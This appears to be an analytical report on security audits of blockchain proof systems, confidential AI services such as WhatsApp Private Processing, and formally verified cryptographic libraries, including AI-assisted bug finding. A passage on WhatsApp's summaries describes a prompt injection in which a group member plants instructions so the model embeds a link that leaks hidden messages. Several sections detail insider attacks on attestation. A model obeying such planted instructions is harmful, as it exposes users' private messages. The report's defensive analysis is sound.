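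A code change made after an audit introduced a flaw at Starknet, a blockchain system that held about $400 million of users' assets in July 2026. Starknet relies on software that checks mathematical proofs that its transactions followed the rules. The audit firm zkSecurity examined a July 2025 version of this software. In June 2026, a restructuring of the code removed a check the audit had relied on. Whoever produced the proofs could then choose one of the numbers freely and so pass off a false calculation as correct. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how Sun's company, Axiom, found the flaw and forged a proof to confirm it. Assets were at risk only if an attacker controlled the authorised prover, and Starknet's developer, StarkWare, soon fixed the flaw.

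Axiom first wrote that the flaw had survived zkSecurity's audit. After zkSecurity objected, Sun checked the audited commit, found that the flaw did not exist in that version, and corrected the article in August. Without a record of the audited commit, the two firms might not have been able to settle whether the auditors had missed the flaw.

The 29% figure also excludes attackers outside the threat model, who are harder to quantify. For example, a perfect audit of Bybit's wallet contract would not have changed the chance of a phishing attack.

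### What AI changed in 2026

In 2026 Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, wrote in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that with AI his firm had gone from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200 for certain clients. An auditor runs many specialised agents across the code at once and then checks what they report. AI was the first to find about 20% of all the bugs the firm reports to clients. Guido doesn't break the 200 down by severity, and he chose clients whose code and scope suited the method.

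A more specific case is zlib, a widely used compression library. In a joint project with OpenAI, Trail of Bits gave the model GPT-5.5-Cyber the goal of finding a certain class of dangerous bugs in it. Reviewers had already read zlib so thoroughly that another reading seemed unlikely to find much, so the model built a set of fuzzers instead. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), these covered a dozen entry points and reached code that the default build leaves out. The most successful one produced states that arise only when the operating system is slow to accept data. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks to do this work. It withheld details of the findings until the maintainers could fix them, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious they were. If the findings hold up, they show that even a well-audited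 library can still contain flaws after years of review.

In the first week of the same project, Trail of Bits' engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes finding bugs as now easy compared with the work of confirming, rating and fixing them. Without guidance, models tended to rate everything as critical. They produced far fewer false alarms for PyCA, a Python cryptography project, because its documentation explains which problems count as security flaws. A written threat model thus helps an AI reviewer much as security instructions helped the developers in the experiments.

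Least Authority, another audit firm, spent seven weeks on an AI-assisted audit of five code repositories for the cryptocurrency Zcash. The auditors spent two to three weeks collecting possible flaws and three weeks sorting them and writing the reports. They confirmed 47 issues, six of them high-severity. They also rejected many duplicates and false alarms but did not publish how many, so readers can't tell how often the models were right.

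These are all accounts by firms that sell audits, and in Trail of Bits' case OpenAI was a partner. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran a more independent test in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They tested 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software on 120 flaws that people had found in smart-contract audit contests. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5%. Since the models might have seen these flaws in training, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real attacks that happened after all the models were released. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade, or 65%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

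In one contest project, none of the 26 combinations found either of two flaws in how a wallet checked signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the relevant code as secure. A developer who trusted that verdict would have been worse off than one with no report, because she might have stopped looking.

The test has gaps too. Peng and colleagues did not penalise false alarms and ran most combinations only once. They can't show whether AI is better or worse than people, because the contest set included only flaws that people had found. The experiments ended on 8 March 2026, and more capable models have come out since. Zhou works for the security firm BlockSec, where Peng was an intern, and their conclusion that agents can't replace human judgement suits a company that employs auditors. OpenAI, which helped create the original benchmark, has the opposite interest.

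### Stronger evidence that expires sooner

Searching code for security flaws has become cheaper as well as faster. According to a post quoted in Casa's *How We Built a Reliable AI Pentester*, a thorough outside penetration test and code audit used to cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take a month. Monad, a blockchain project, says an AI scan costs between the low thousands and the mid tens of thousands of dollars, and that quality varies a lot between providers.

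If software has a 50% chance of containing a severe flaw, a clean report from an audit that detects 60% of such flaws lowers that chance to 29%. If better tools raise the detection rate to 90%, a clean report lowers it to 9%. When it is published, such a report is therefore stronger evidence than one made with the older tools would have been.

An old audit report offers less assurance than it used to because attackers are now more likely to find the flaws that the audit missed. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code has not changed. This is too strong if it means that the code has become more likely to contain a flaw, since that chance is still 29%. But if attackers used to find one in ten such flaws within a year and now find half of them, the yearly chance of an attack through a flaw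 that the audit missed rises from about 3% to 14%.

There is some evidence that attackers are getting faster. The security firm PeckShield, cited by zkSecurity, recorded 16 cryptocurrency hacks in January 2026, about 40 in each month from April to June, and 50 in August. These counts don't show that AI caused the increase. In Peng and colleagues' test, agents made 110 attempts of up to six hours each and turned none of the 22 real flaws into a profitable attack. But three months later, Axiom's AI auditor forged its Starknet proof without human direction, according to the company.

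Defenders can also repeat the search. If a second audit found 90% of the flaws that the first one missed, a second clean report would lower the 29% to about 4%, and the yearly chance of an attack from 14% to about 2%. The 90% figure is optimistic, because flaws that survive one search are probably harder to find than average. zkSecurity, which sells a continuous AI auditor, admits its own tools missed bugs it found later. It expects live systems to need a new audit every few months. The firm would profit from this, but the calculation above also supports repeat audits.

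A clean report can go out of date when better tools are released as well as when the code changes. Anthropic released a newer Claude model the day before Least Authority delivered its Zcash reports. The firm had named the two models it used, so Zcash's developers can at least tell which model's search is out of date.

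## What can cryptographers establish about an AI service?

A company that offers confidential inference promises that even its own engineers can't read users' requests. An ordinary AI company's privacy policy may forbid employees to read them, but it doesn't stop an employee who ignores it. To check that the engineers can't read requests, auditors have to treat the company that hired them as the attacker.

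Meta hired two firms to assess the security of Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, before launching it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 findings, eight of them high-severity, after a team of six from Trail of Bits spent 12 person-weeks on the system in February 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings after NCC Group, a British security firm, spent 115 person-days (23 person-weeks) on it in the first half of the same year. NCC Group rated no finding higher than medium, despite spending nearly twice as much effort.

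### How a phone checks a computer it can't see

Private Processing runs on AMD server processors with a feature called SEV-SNP. The model runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted on a real one. Ordinarily the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read everything in their memory. With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator with full control of the host should see only scrambled data.

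A small secure processor on the AMD chip produces the remote attestation that the phone checks. At start-up, this processor measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the input. The virtual machine then generates a pair of encryption keys and gives the secure processor a hash of the public one. The secure processor puts both hashes into an attestation report and signs it with a key unique to the chip, for which AMD issues a certificate. If the phone verifies the certificate, the signature and both hashes, it encrypts its request so that only the measured program on a genuine chip should be able to read it.

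The phone still needs a way to check which measurements are acceptable. Meta changes the software too often to build a fixed list into the app, so it submits each new measurement to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs it and publishes it in a log. The phone rejects any measurement without Cloudflare's signature. Meta could still write a program that copies users' messages, but the program's measurement would have to appear in the log. Meta has also promised to publish the program itself so that researchers can analyze it.

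### Hiding who is asking

If Meta's engineers compromised one of the machines and could recognise a particular person's requests, they could send only those requests to it, with little risk of discovery. Meta therefore tries to make users impossible to single out. Fastly, a separate infrastructure company, runs the relay that hides users' network addresses from Meta, and Fastly can't read the requests. When a request reaches Meta's gateway, its contents are still encrypted for the virtual machine behind it.

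Meta also wants to limit how many requests each person sends, without learning who sends them. It does this with anonymous tokens. The phone picks a random string x and converts it to a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. It disguises this point by adding a random multiple r of a fixed public point G, and sends H(x) + r·G to the token server. The server multiplies what it receives by its secret key k and sends back

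k·(H(x) + r·G) = k·H(x) + r·(k·G).

The server's public key is Y = k·G, so the phone can subtract r·Y and is left with k·H(x). When the phone later makes a request, it presents x together with a hash of x and k·H(x). The server can recompute k·H(x) to confirm that it issued the token, but it has never seen x before and can't tell which user the token went to.

Hess and colleagues noticed that nothing forced the server to multiply by the right key. It could instead send a targeted user a random point, so that her token would later fail and the failure would identify her. They recommended that the server also send a proof that it had used the right key, and later marked the finding as resolved.

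A simpler attack was also possible because Meta's own servers gave phones the public keys for the tokens and for the relay encryption. Meta could have given one user a unique key and recognised all her later requests. Both firms reported this problem for the relay keys. Meta now signs the key configuration and has Fastly distribute it, so it can't give one user a special key without Fastly's help.

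### Four ways to fool the phone

Most of the high-severity findings were about the evidence the phone relies on. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of them. In each case, the phone's checks would have passed and the phone would have sent the messages to an attacker. None of the four involved a weakness in an encryption algorithm.

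The measurement covers the software that is present when the virtual machine starts. The machine then copied some unmeasured settings from a disk that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Linux treats one of these, LD_PRELOAD, as an instruction to load extra code. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer with access to the host could point it at a malicious program named evil.json. The virtual machine would copy this program along with its real configuration files, because it accepted any file in a certain folder whose name ended in .json. The measurement would still be correct even though the machine was running spyware. Meta now restricts the variables to harmless characters and explicitly rejects LD_PRELOAD.

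ACPI tables describe a machine's hardware to its operating system and can contain small routines that the system runs at startup. The host supplied these tables too, and the measurement left them out. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a device that did not exist, with a routine that wrote the value DEADBEEF to a chosen place in memory. After the virtual machine had started, they found DEADBEEF there. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or keys. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the virtual machine's own operating system runs the routine. Meta fixed the problem with a bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

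The third flaw was in how the phone checked the version of the secure processor's own software, its firmware. Old versions have known vulnerabilities that let an attacker take over the secure processor and make it sign false reports. The phone therefore required a minimum version, but it read the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware writes. An attacker who controls the firmware can put any version number in the report. AMD already provided a better source in the certificate for each signing key, which states the firmware version the key belongs to. AMD derives each key from the chip's secret and the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. The phone now compares the version in the report with the one in the certificate.

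The last of the four was a lack of freshness. The attestation report contained nothing specific to the current connection, so the same report would work for any number of phones. Anyone who extracted the encryption key from a virtual machine could keep the key and the matching report and use them to impersonate Meta's service from any computer. In the scenario that Hess and colleagues describe, engineers buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it and tamper with its memory until they get the key. They then install an ordinary computer in Meta's network that uses the key to read requests as they pass. Such an attack may fail many times and be easy to notice, which matters in a data centre but not in a private workshop, and it would have needed to succeed only once. The phone now sends a random number at the start of each connection, and the report must include it.

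Trail of Bits reported 28 findings, of which Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight open. The open findings are all low-severity or informational, but two of the partly resolved ones are high-severity: phones accepted chips that did not belong to Meta, and outsiders can't rebuild the software from source. The firm therefore slightly overstates the fixes when it writes that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

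### Matching the two lists

Two firms examined the same system at about the same time, which is rare, and both reports are public. Neither report compares its findings with the other's, but in five cases a finding in one clearly describes the same flaw as a finding in the other.

| Flaw | Rating by Trail of Bits | Rating by NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own servers hand out the relay keys | Medium | Medium |
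| Cloudflare's approvals of old software never expire | Informational | Medium |
| The virtual machine reads a settings file that nobody measured | High | Low |
| Phones accept AMD chips that don't belong to Meta | High | Low |
| Phones don't check the firmware version against the certificate | High | Low |

Three more pairs of findings probably match. Both firms reported that phones or servers could mistake one kind of approved software for another, and that the length of an encrypted message can leak information. NCC Group also reported that the attestation certificates lasted too long, which overlaps with the freshness problem but may not be identical to it.

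NCC Group and Trail of Bits agreed that exploiting the flaw in the firmware check would be harmful and hard to do, but someone who read only their summary tables would think they disagreed. NCC Group combines the harm and difficulty of an attack in one score, so when Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the impact as high and the exploitability as low, the overall rating was low. Trail of Bits rated the severity and difficulty separately, both as high.

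The two teams found different problems in the settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that somebody could change its network addresses and port numbers without detection, and they rated the impact as low. Hess and colleagues saw that the same file could load arbitrary code through the LD_PRELOAD variable. The repair that Bakos Lang and colleagues later checked allows only a fixed list of variable names, so it also blocks LD_PRELOAD. But if Meta had hired only NCC Group, it would have had less reason to fix the file quickly.

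Three of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings have no counterpart among NCC Group's 21. The first concerns the ACPI tables. The second is that the virtual machines did not check whether they were sending data to a genuine Nvidia graphics processor in its confidential mode, so a malicious device could have posed as one. The third is the problem of rebuilding the software from source, which NCC Group discussed and made recommendations about but did not count as a finding. NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could give the virtual machine a working network card, through which data might leave. Trail of Bits did not report this, but it did report that the hypervisor could reach the machine through unnecessary input and output ports.

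### Estimating what both firms missed

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch n1 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch n2 fish and count how many are marked, m. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, the share of marked fish in the second catch should be about the same as in the whole lake:

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, and so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

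This is called capture-recapture. In an audit, the first firm's findings are the marked fish. With five matches, the estimate for Private Processing is 28 × 21 / 5, or about 118 flaws. The two firms found 44 distinct flaws, so about 74 would remain undiscovered. With all eight matches, the estimate is 28 × 21 / 8, or about 74 flaws in total, of which the firms found 41 and missed about 33. The result depends heavily on a few judgement calls about what counts as the same flaw.

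The method also assumes that both firms had the same audit scope, but their scopes only partly overlapped. Trail of Bits excluded log filtering and prompt injection by malicious users, and at least three of NCC Group's findings concern these areas. Trail of Bits could not have matched those findings, so including them raises the estimate. Without those three, the estimate falls from 118 to 28 × 18 / 5, or about 101.

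Repairs between the two audits would have a similar effect, since the second firm can't find a flaw that has already been fixed. This was probably a small problem here, because NCC Group started in late January and read the code as it stood then, and Trail of Bits worked through February and delivered its draft on 4 March.

Other departures push the estimate down. Both firms will tend to find the easier flaws, which produces more matches than chance would. The firms also worked for the same client, from at least some of the same design documents. If Meta told either firm what the other had found, that would increase the number of matches further.

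Finally, the count of flaws depends on how each firm groups them into findings. Bakos Lang and colleagues put dozens of missing settings for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a single finding. Hess and colleagues listed the token keys and the relay keys as two findings, although Meta repaired both with the same mechanism. If one firm had split its findings differently, the estimate would change even though the software was the same.

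So we can't conclude that 74 or 33 flaws were left in WhatsApp, but the small overlap is still informative. NCC Group had nearly twice the time and matched between five and eight of Trail of Bits' 28 findings. Of the eight that Trail of Bits considered high-severity, it matched three for certain and perhaps five (38% to 63%). Eight cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and NCC Group may have seen some of the others but not thought them worth listing as numbered findings. Still, the small overlap suggests that even a long audit by specialists can miss a large share of the serious flaws, and that hiring a second firm is worth the fee.

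### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has built a similar service for phones, called Private AI Compute, which NCC Group reviewed between April and September 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the work took 100 person-days, 85 for the review itself and 15 for writing the public summary. The reviewers spent 21 of those 85 person-days on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on the relay and other selected components.

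Google's promise is weaker than WhatsApp's. A WhatsApp phone checks the server's attestation itself, whereas Google's client, according to Anderson and colleagues, trusts a public key that Google has built into it. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime is supposed to issue that token only after checking the server's attestation. This should stop a rogue administrator, since no single insider controls all these systems, but Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that user data would be exposed if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it.

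They consider this unavoidable, because the model has to run on unencrypted data and Google designs the chips it runs on. In theory, a company could compute on encrypted data, or split the work among several companies so that none sees all of it. But any modern AI task needs millions to billions of times more computation than these methods can handle. The argument is sound about the chips, but it doesn't explain why the phone has to leave the attestation check to Google. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future.

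The scope also excluded the phone apps and the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. In the WhatsApp audits, the unmeasured settings and the ACPI tables were flaws in how virtual machines start up on that kind of platform. This review would probably have missed any such flaw in Google's service.

The most notable finding concerned the relay that hides users' network addresses. Anderson and colleagues reported that an attacker could use timing to unmask users under certain conditions, but they rated the exploitability as low. If a phone sends something to the relay and a request leaves it a moment later, the two probably belong together, even though the attacker can read neither. Google called the risk theoretical and replied that too many people use the service at once for any one person's traffic to stand out.

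Google's reply is reasonable for a single request but weaker for repeated requests from the same person. Suppose a million people use the service and 1,000 of them send a request within the same few seconds. An attacker who watches both sides of the relay has 1,000 candidates for any one request. But suppose the attacker can tell that three requests came from the same person, perhaps because a compromised server reveals their contents. Only about one other user is likely to have been active by chance on the first two occasions, and almost certainly no other user was active on all three. The defence also depends on how busy the service is, and neither NCC Group's summary of the finding nor Google's reply gives figures for this.

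Hess and colleagues described how an insider could direct all requests from one region to a single data centre, then guess who sent each request by comparing the times at which users fetch tokens with the times at which requests arrive. The insider could check a guess by sending the target a few messages and waiting for her phone to request a summary. Meta answered that such attacks would be difficult once the service had enough users, and that it would change how phones fetch tokens.

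WhatsApp's service has two more such leaks, both specific to language models. Encryption hides the content of an answer but not its length. An insider could train a model to give unusually long answers, padded with invisible characters, whenever a chat contains certain keywords, and then watch the network for long answers. The other leak is in the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. The text affects which parts of memory the tokeniser reads, and the host can observe a good deal about which parts a virtual machine reads, though not their contents. Hess and colleagues did not attempt this attack, but they suggested running the tokeniser on the phone instead. Meta left both findings open and said it would continue to harden the system.

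### What the audits take for granted

Cryptographers can compare a program with the published standard it is supposed to follow, and NCC Group did so for each of the main protocols. It found no material difference from the standard in how WhatsApp encrypts requests for the relay, and no fault in WhatsApp's unusual but legitimate method of adding attestation to ordinary encrypted connections. Trail of Bits found no sign that user data was available to Meta during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. These findings hold only if certain companies are honest, the chips work as AMD and Nvidia say, and the software in use is the software the auditors read.

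Trusting attestation reports from AMD chips requires trusting AMD to be honest and careful, because it keeps a copy of the secret from which it derives each chip's signing keys. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, someone who stole these secrets or persuaded AMD to share them could forge attestation reports. Nvidia is harder to assess because it has not published how attestation works on its graphics processors.

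An attacker can also extract a signing key from a chip by disturbing its power supply at the right moment. Academic researchers have done this at low cost, and Hess and colleagues note that keys extracted from AMD chips are freely available online. AMD continued to issue seven-year certificates for those chips, and its revocation lists don't cover the keys of individual chips. SEV-SNP was not designed to withstand tampering with the memory modules while the machine is running. The table it uses to track who may change which part of memory has no cryptographic protection, so a custom-made memory module could alter it. Trail of Bits also mentions newer physical attacks on AMD's system and its Intel counterparts.

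Guards at Meta's data centres only partly protect against physical attacks. When the audits began, phones running WhatsApp accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could have bought one and tampered with it at home. Both auditing firms reported this. Meta has since published the identities of its approved machines in an external log, so outsiders can check whether a chip belongs to one of them. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans a cryptographic check that would fully resolve the problem. Trail of Bits counts the finding as partly resolved. Bakos Lang and colleagues thought physical attacks improbable, assuming the system verifies that each chip belongs to Meta, but when they checked the repairs in April 2025, they marked that protection "Not Fixed".

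Both firms excluded collusion from their reviews. If Fastly and Meta compared their records, they could work out who had sent which request. Cloudflare and Meta could secretly approve software together. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta but none with WhatsApp's users, so users have to rely on the two companies' fear for their reputations.

Hess and colleagues also found that Cloudflare and Meta could rewrite the log's history, because its entries are not linked to one another. Their summary nevertheless calls the log append-only, meaning that nobody can change old entries. If each entry included a hash of the previous one, two people who agreed on the latest entry would know that they agreed on all the earlier ones. Bakos Lang and colleagues likewise found Meta's terminology misleading, since the log was a list of signed hashes. Meta left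 this unchanged and promised a better design later.

Approvals also have to expire, or Meta could keep using an old version with a known vulnerability. Trail of Bits suggested 24 hours as a long-term goal, and NCC Group mentioned that about a week is common for comparable certificates. Meta chose 90 days, and both firms accepted the fix.

The auditors read source code, but phones check the hash of the finished program built from it, and outsiders can't repeat the build to see whether they get the same result. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could exploit this. The engineer replaces the bootloader with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash but behaves normally in every test. The engineer then varies a malicious start-up file until its hash matches in those 4 bytes, which takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts. A computer can do that, but it can't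 make the roughly 2²⁵⁶ attempts needed to match all 32 bytes. Meta has since automated the build and now records where each component comes from. This makes it harder for one engineer to cheat the company, but users still have to trust the company's records.

Outside reviewers may see the model's weights and instructions only under a confidentiality agreement. When Trail of Bits began its review, Meta was storing the models as pickle files, a format that can hide executable code, so a doctored model could have leaked messages from inside the sealed machine. Meta fixed this and, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, now uses safetensors. But the published hash of a model package doesn't cover its file names. An engineer could include a file that reviewers ignore, and later rename the files so that the machine loads it as the model. Meta has not fixed this and replied that these packages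 can't contain executable code.

Meta was still developing Private Processing during both reviews, and Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the version at launch may differ from the one they reviewed. A phone can verify that it is talking to approved software, but not that an auditor has ever examined that software. Like the reviews, a machine-checked proof about the code would apply to only one version.

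### A private answer can still be a bad one

Verifying a service's attestation and encryption does not show whether the model's answers are safe or true. Both can work correctly even if the model omits an important message from a summary or invents a quarrel. Trail of Bits excluded attacks in which users try to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. NCC Group read the model's instructions and judged them fit for their purpose, but a review of a few paragraphs of text cannot show how often the summaries are wrong.

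NCC Group examined the model's behaviour only where it affected privacy. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late can't see the earlier messages, but she could post a message instructing the model to put a link in other people's summaries, with the earlier messages hidden in the address. Anyone who clicked on the link would send those messages to her server. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended showing summaries as plain text, and Meta stopped turning web addresses in them into links. The model may still obey such instructions, but the result is now harmless text or, at worst, a wrong summary.

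Confidentiality probably also makes bad answers harder to find. An ordinary chatbot company can search its records for harmful answers and correct the model. Meta has promised not to see the summaries, so it relies on a second model, inside the same kind of sealed machine, to check them against its standards. If that model misses a bad summary, Meta may not find out unless a user complains.

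## What can formal-methods experts establish?

Formal-methods experts try to prove that no input can make a program go wrong, whereas auditors look for such inputs. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that code meets a written specification. Experts have applied it to several cryptographic libraries, the kind of code that confidential AI services need to encrypt requests.

### A proof about one small function

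A function that computes the absolute value of a whole number x returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. A specification defines what the result must be without describing how to compute it. For this function, it could require that the result is never negative and always equals x or −x.

A verifier can check this by cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which meets both conditions. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive and meets both conditions unless x is −2,147,483,648. A number stored in 32 bits can only run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the function can't return 2,147,483,648. The verifier rejects the program and can report the input that causes the failure. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input.

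The programmer can solve this by adding a pre-condition, a requirement on the caller, in this case never to pass in −2,147,483,648. The guarantee about the result is the post-condition, and together they form a contract. The proof now covers the other 4,294,967,295 inputs. Whenever other verified code calls the function, the verifier also requires a proof that the caller meets the pre-condition.

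*Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* (Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) describes such contracts for Sandwich, a program that sets up encrypted connections through the OpenSSL library. Under one contract, Sandwich may set the minimum version of the encryption protocol only to the one the user configured. The team had to annotate the functions between the user's settings and OpenSSL, in about 1,500 lines of code. An automatic solver then proved all the properties in a few seconds.

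A proof establishes only the properties specified in the contract. If the contract for an absolute-value function required only that the result is never negative, a function that always returned 0 would pass. Real contracts can be this weak. Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, a repackaged copy of code from the messaging app Signal, includes a function that recovers a shared secret key from a received message. Its contract requires only that the key is 32 bytes long, so a function that always returned 32 zero bytes would satisfy it and make the encryption worthless. The contract is still useful, because other code can crash if it receives a key of the wrong length.

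### What the proof leaves to trust

The verification boundary separates code covered by proofs from code trusted without them. Even code covered by proofs depends on several things the proofs don't establish.

People write the specification, and they can get it wrong. A bug in the proof tool can also make it accept an invalid proof. Often the tool checks a translation of the code rather than the original. Cryspen, which builds verified cryptographic software, uses a program called hax to translate Rust code into F*, a language designed for proofs. If hax translates the code incorrectly, the proof may not hold for the original program.

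After the proof, a compiler turns the Rust code into machine instructions and can introduce new problems. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) warns that compilers can turn code written to take the same time for every secret into instructions whose timing depends on the secret. An attacker who measures the time can then learn something about the secret. Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, says the company doesn't prove that its compiled programs are free of such leaks. The processor also has to carry out the instructions as its manual describes.

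Unverified code passes values into the verified core and handles the results. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that they have verified that certificates "are correctly validated", but their contracts show only that Sandwich gives OpenSSL the right settings. OpenSSL does the validating, and it was not verified.

The security of cryptographic software also depends on the mathematics, because a program can follow an encryption standard perfectly while the standard itself is breakable. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a group of cryptographers found the attack would take more computation than known attacks on those standards, so it broke nothing in practice. If it had broken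 the standards, the proofs about the code would still have been valid.

### Thirteen faults in libcrux

Libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, includes two of the new lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signatures. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. The current version of the paper refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. Kobeissi places nine of the vulnerabilities in unverified code and four inside the verification boundary.

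He runs Symbolic Software, a review firm that competes with Cryspen. In May 2026 Symbolic Software released a faster rival to hpke-rs, so he benefits if people lose confidence in Cryspen's work. But the code is public, so anyone can check his examples, and Cryspen has fixed several of the faults, crediting him in some cases.

The fault with the clearest effect on users was in unverified code. Signal uses libcrux in its post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation so that a stolen key reveals little. ML-KEM's messages are large, and Signal wanted to handle them in pieces. Bhargavan (2025) says in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen built an incremental interface for this at Signal's request. In the copy on Docs.rs, a replying phone can compute the first 960 bytes of its answer from a 64-byte header. It then saves 2,080 bytes of working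 data until another 1,152 bytes of the sender's key arrive, and computes the last 128 bytes.

Programs differ in how they order the bytes of a number. Stored in two bytes, the number 2 is "0, 2" if the most significant byte comes first and "2, 0" if the least significant byte does. A program that expects the other order reads 512. According to Kobeissi, libcrux's versions for different processors handled byte order inconsistently, which caused real decryption failures in Signal's ratchet. Red Sky Alliance, summarizing his paper in *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, places the fault in the incremental interface and says it affected users on several operating systems until it was fixed. A proof that ML-KEM's arithmetic is correct doesn't prevent such failures if the arithmetic receives numbers with their bytes in the wrong order.

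Another fault in unverified code disabled a security check. Software that verifies an ML-DSA signature must reject it if any number in one part of the signature reaches a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest variant. Libcrux doubled one term in the formula for this limit, which raised it to 262,066. That part of a signature can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that a dishonest signer could use this to make signatures that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. Cryspen fixed the fault on 4 March 2026.

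### A wrong formula inside the boundary

One of the four faults inside the boundary concerns rounding. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. To expand a compressed number y again, the standard multiplies it by 3,329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

Decompress(y) = ⌊(3,329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

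Libcrux's specification for decompression added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That number, about half of 3,329, would have been right for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives ⌊3,337/16⌋ = 208, but the specification gives ⌊4,993/16⌋ = 312. Bhargavan introduced the mistake in August 2024, in the first version of the file, according to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*.

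The specification and the standard disagree on every input for all the values of d that ML-KEM uses except d = 11. For d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both turn 0 into 0, for example. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the problem by saying that they disagree on every input for d = 11 too.

The Rust code that people run had the right formula. An attempt to prove that it met the specification should therefore have failed and exposed the specification's mistake. But Cryspen's build system had marked the relevant module as "admitted", so F* accepted its claims without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified.

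A skipped check hid a false proof in libcrux. According to one statement, a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, only ever returns numbers that fit in one bit. F* could have rejected this statement only by checking it, but by default the build skipped modules that take a long time to verify. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no place where anyone had switched on the full check.

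Another specification left out a transformation step in encryption, which the running code performed correctly. The last of the four defined the multiplication of x and y as x times x. The running code was unaffected because it uses the processor's own multiplication. Symbolic Software argues that proofs built on this definition would succeed for any code, right or wrong. That claim seems too strong because, by Symbolic Software's own account, the definition was hidden from the solver, which used separate statements that describe ordinary multiplication. The definition contradicts those statements, which is a serious defect in a proof system, but the contradiction could do damage only if a proof made the definition visible to the solver.

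### Cryspen's reply

When Bhargavan published his reply on 12 February 2026, the reported faults were all in unverified code. He argues that one should expect to find them there. Verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program so that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and it was never meant to replace testers or reviewers.

He supports this with nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from its 245,000 lines of verified F* code, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs users found were in those 1,800 lines, for example in code that handles byte order. The developers also found two mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Since the unverified C is only about 1% of the library's C and assembly,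 the verified part has a very good record.

He adds that libcrux is a young library, with version numbers below 0.1, and that its repository documents which modules have proofs. He admits that he introduced one of the bugs, in fallback code that runs on certain ARM processors but never ran on his test machines. He also writes, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and invites people to find some.

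Symbolic Software answered within days with the two wrong ML-KEM specifications and the false proof, and added the multiplication error on 19 February. None of the four is known to have made the running code compute a wrong result. Whether they refute Bhargavan's sentence depends on what "verified code" means. If it means code whose proofs a machine has checked, the admitted modules don't count, and the sentence may still be true. But then Cryspen's documentation wrongly listed those modules as verified, and a customer who relied on that list would have believed in proofs that nobody had run.

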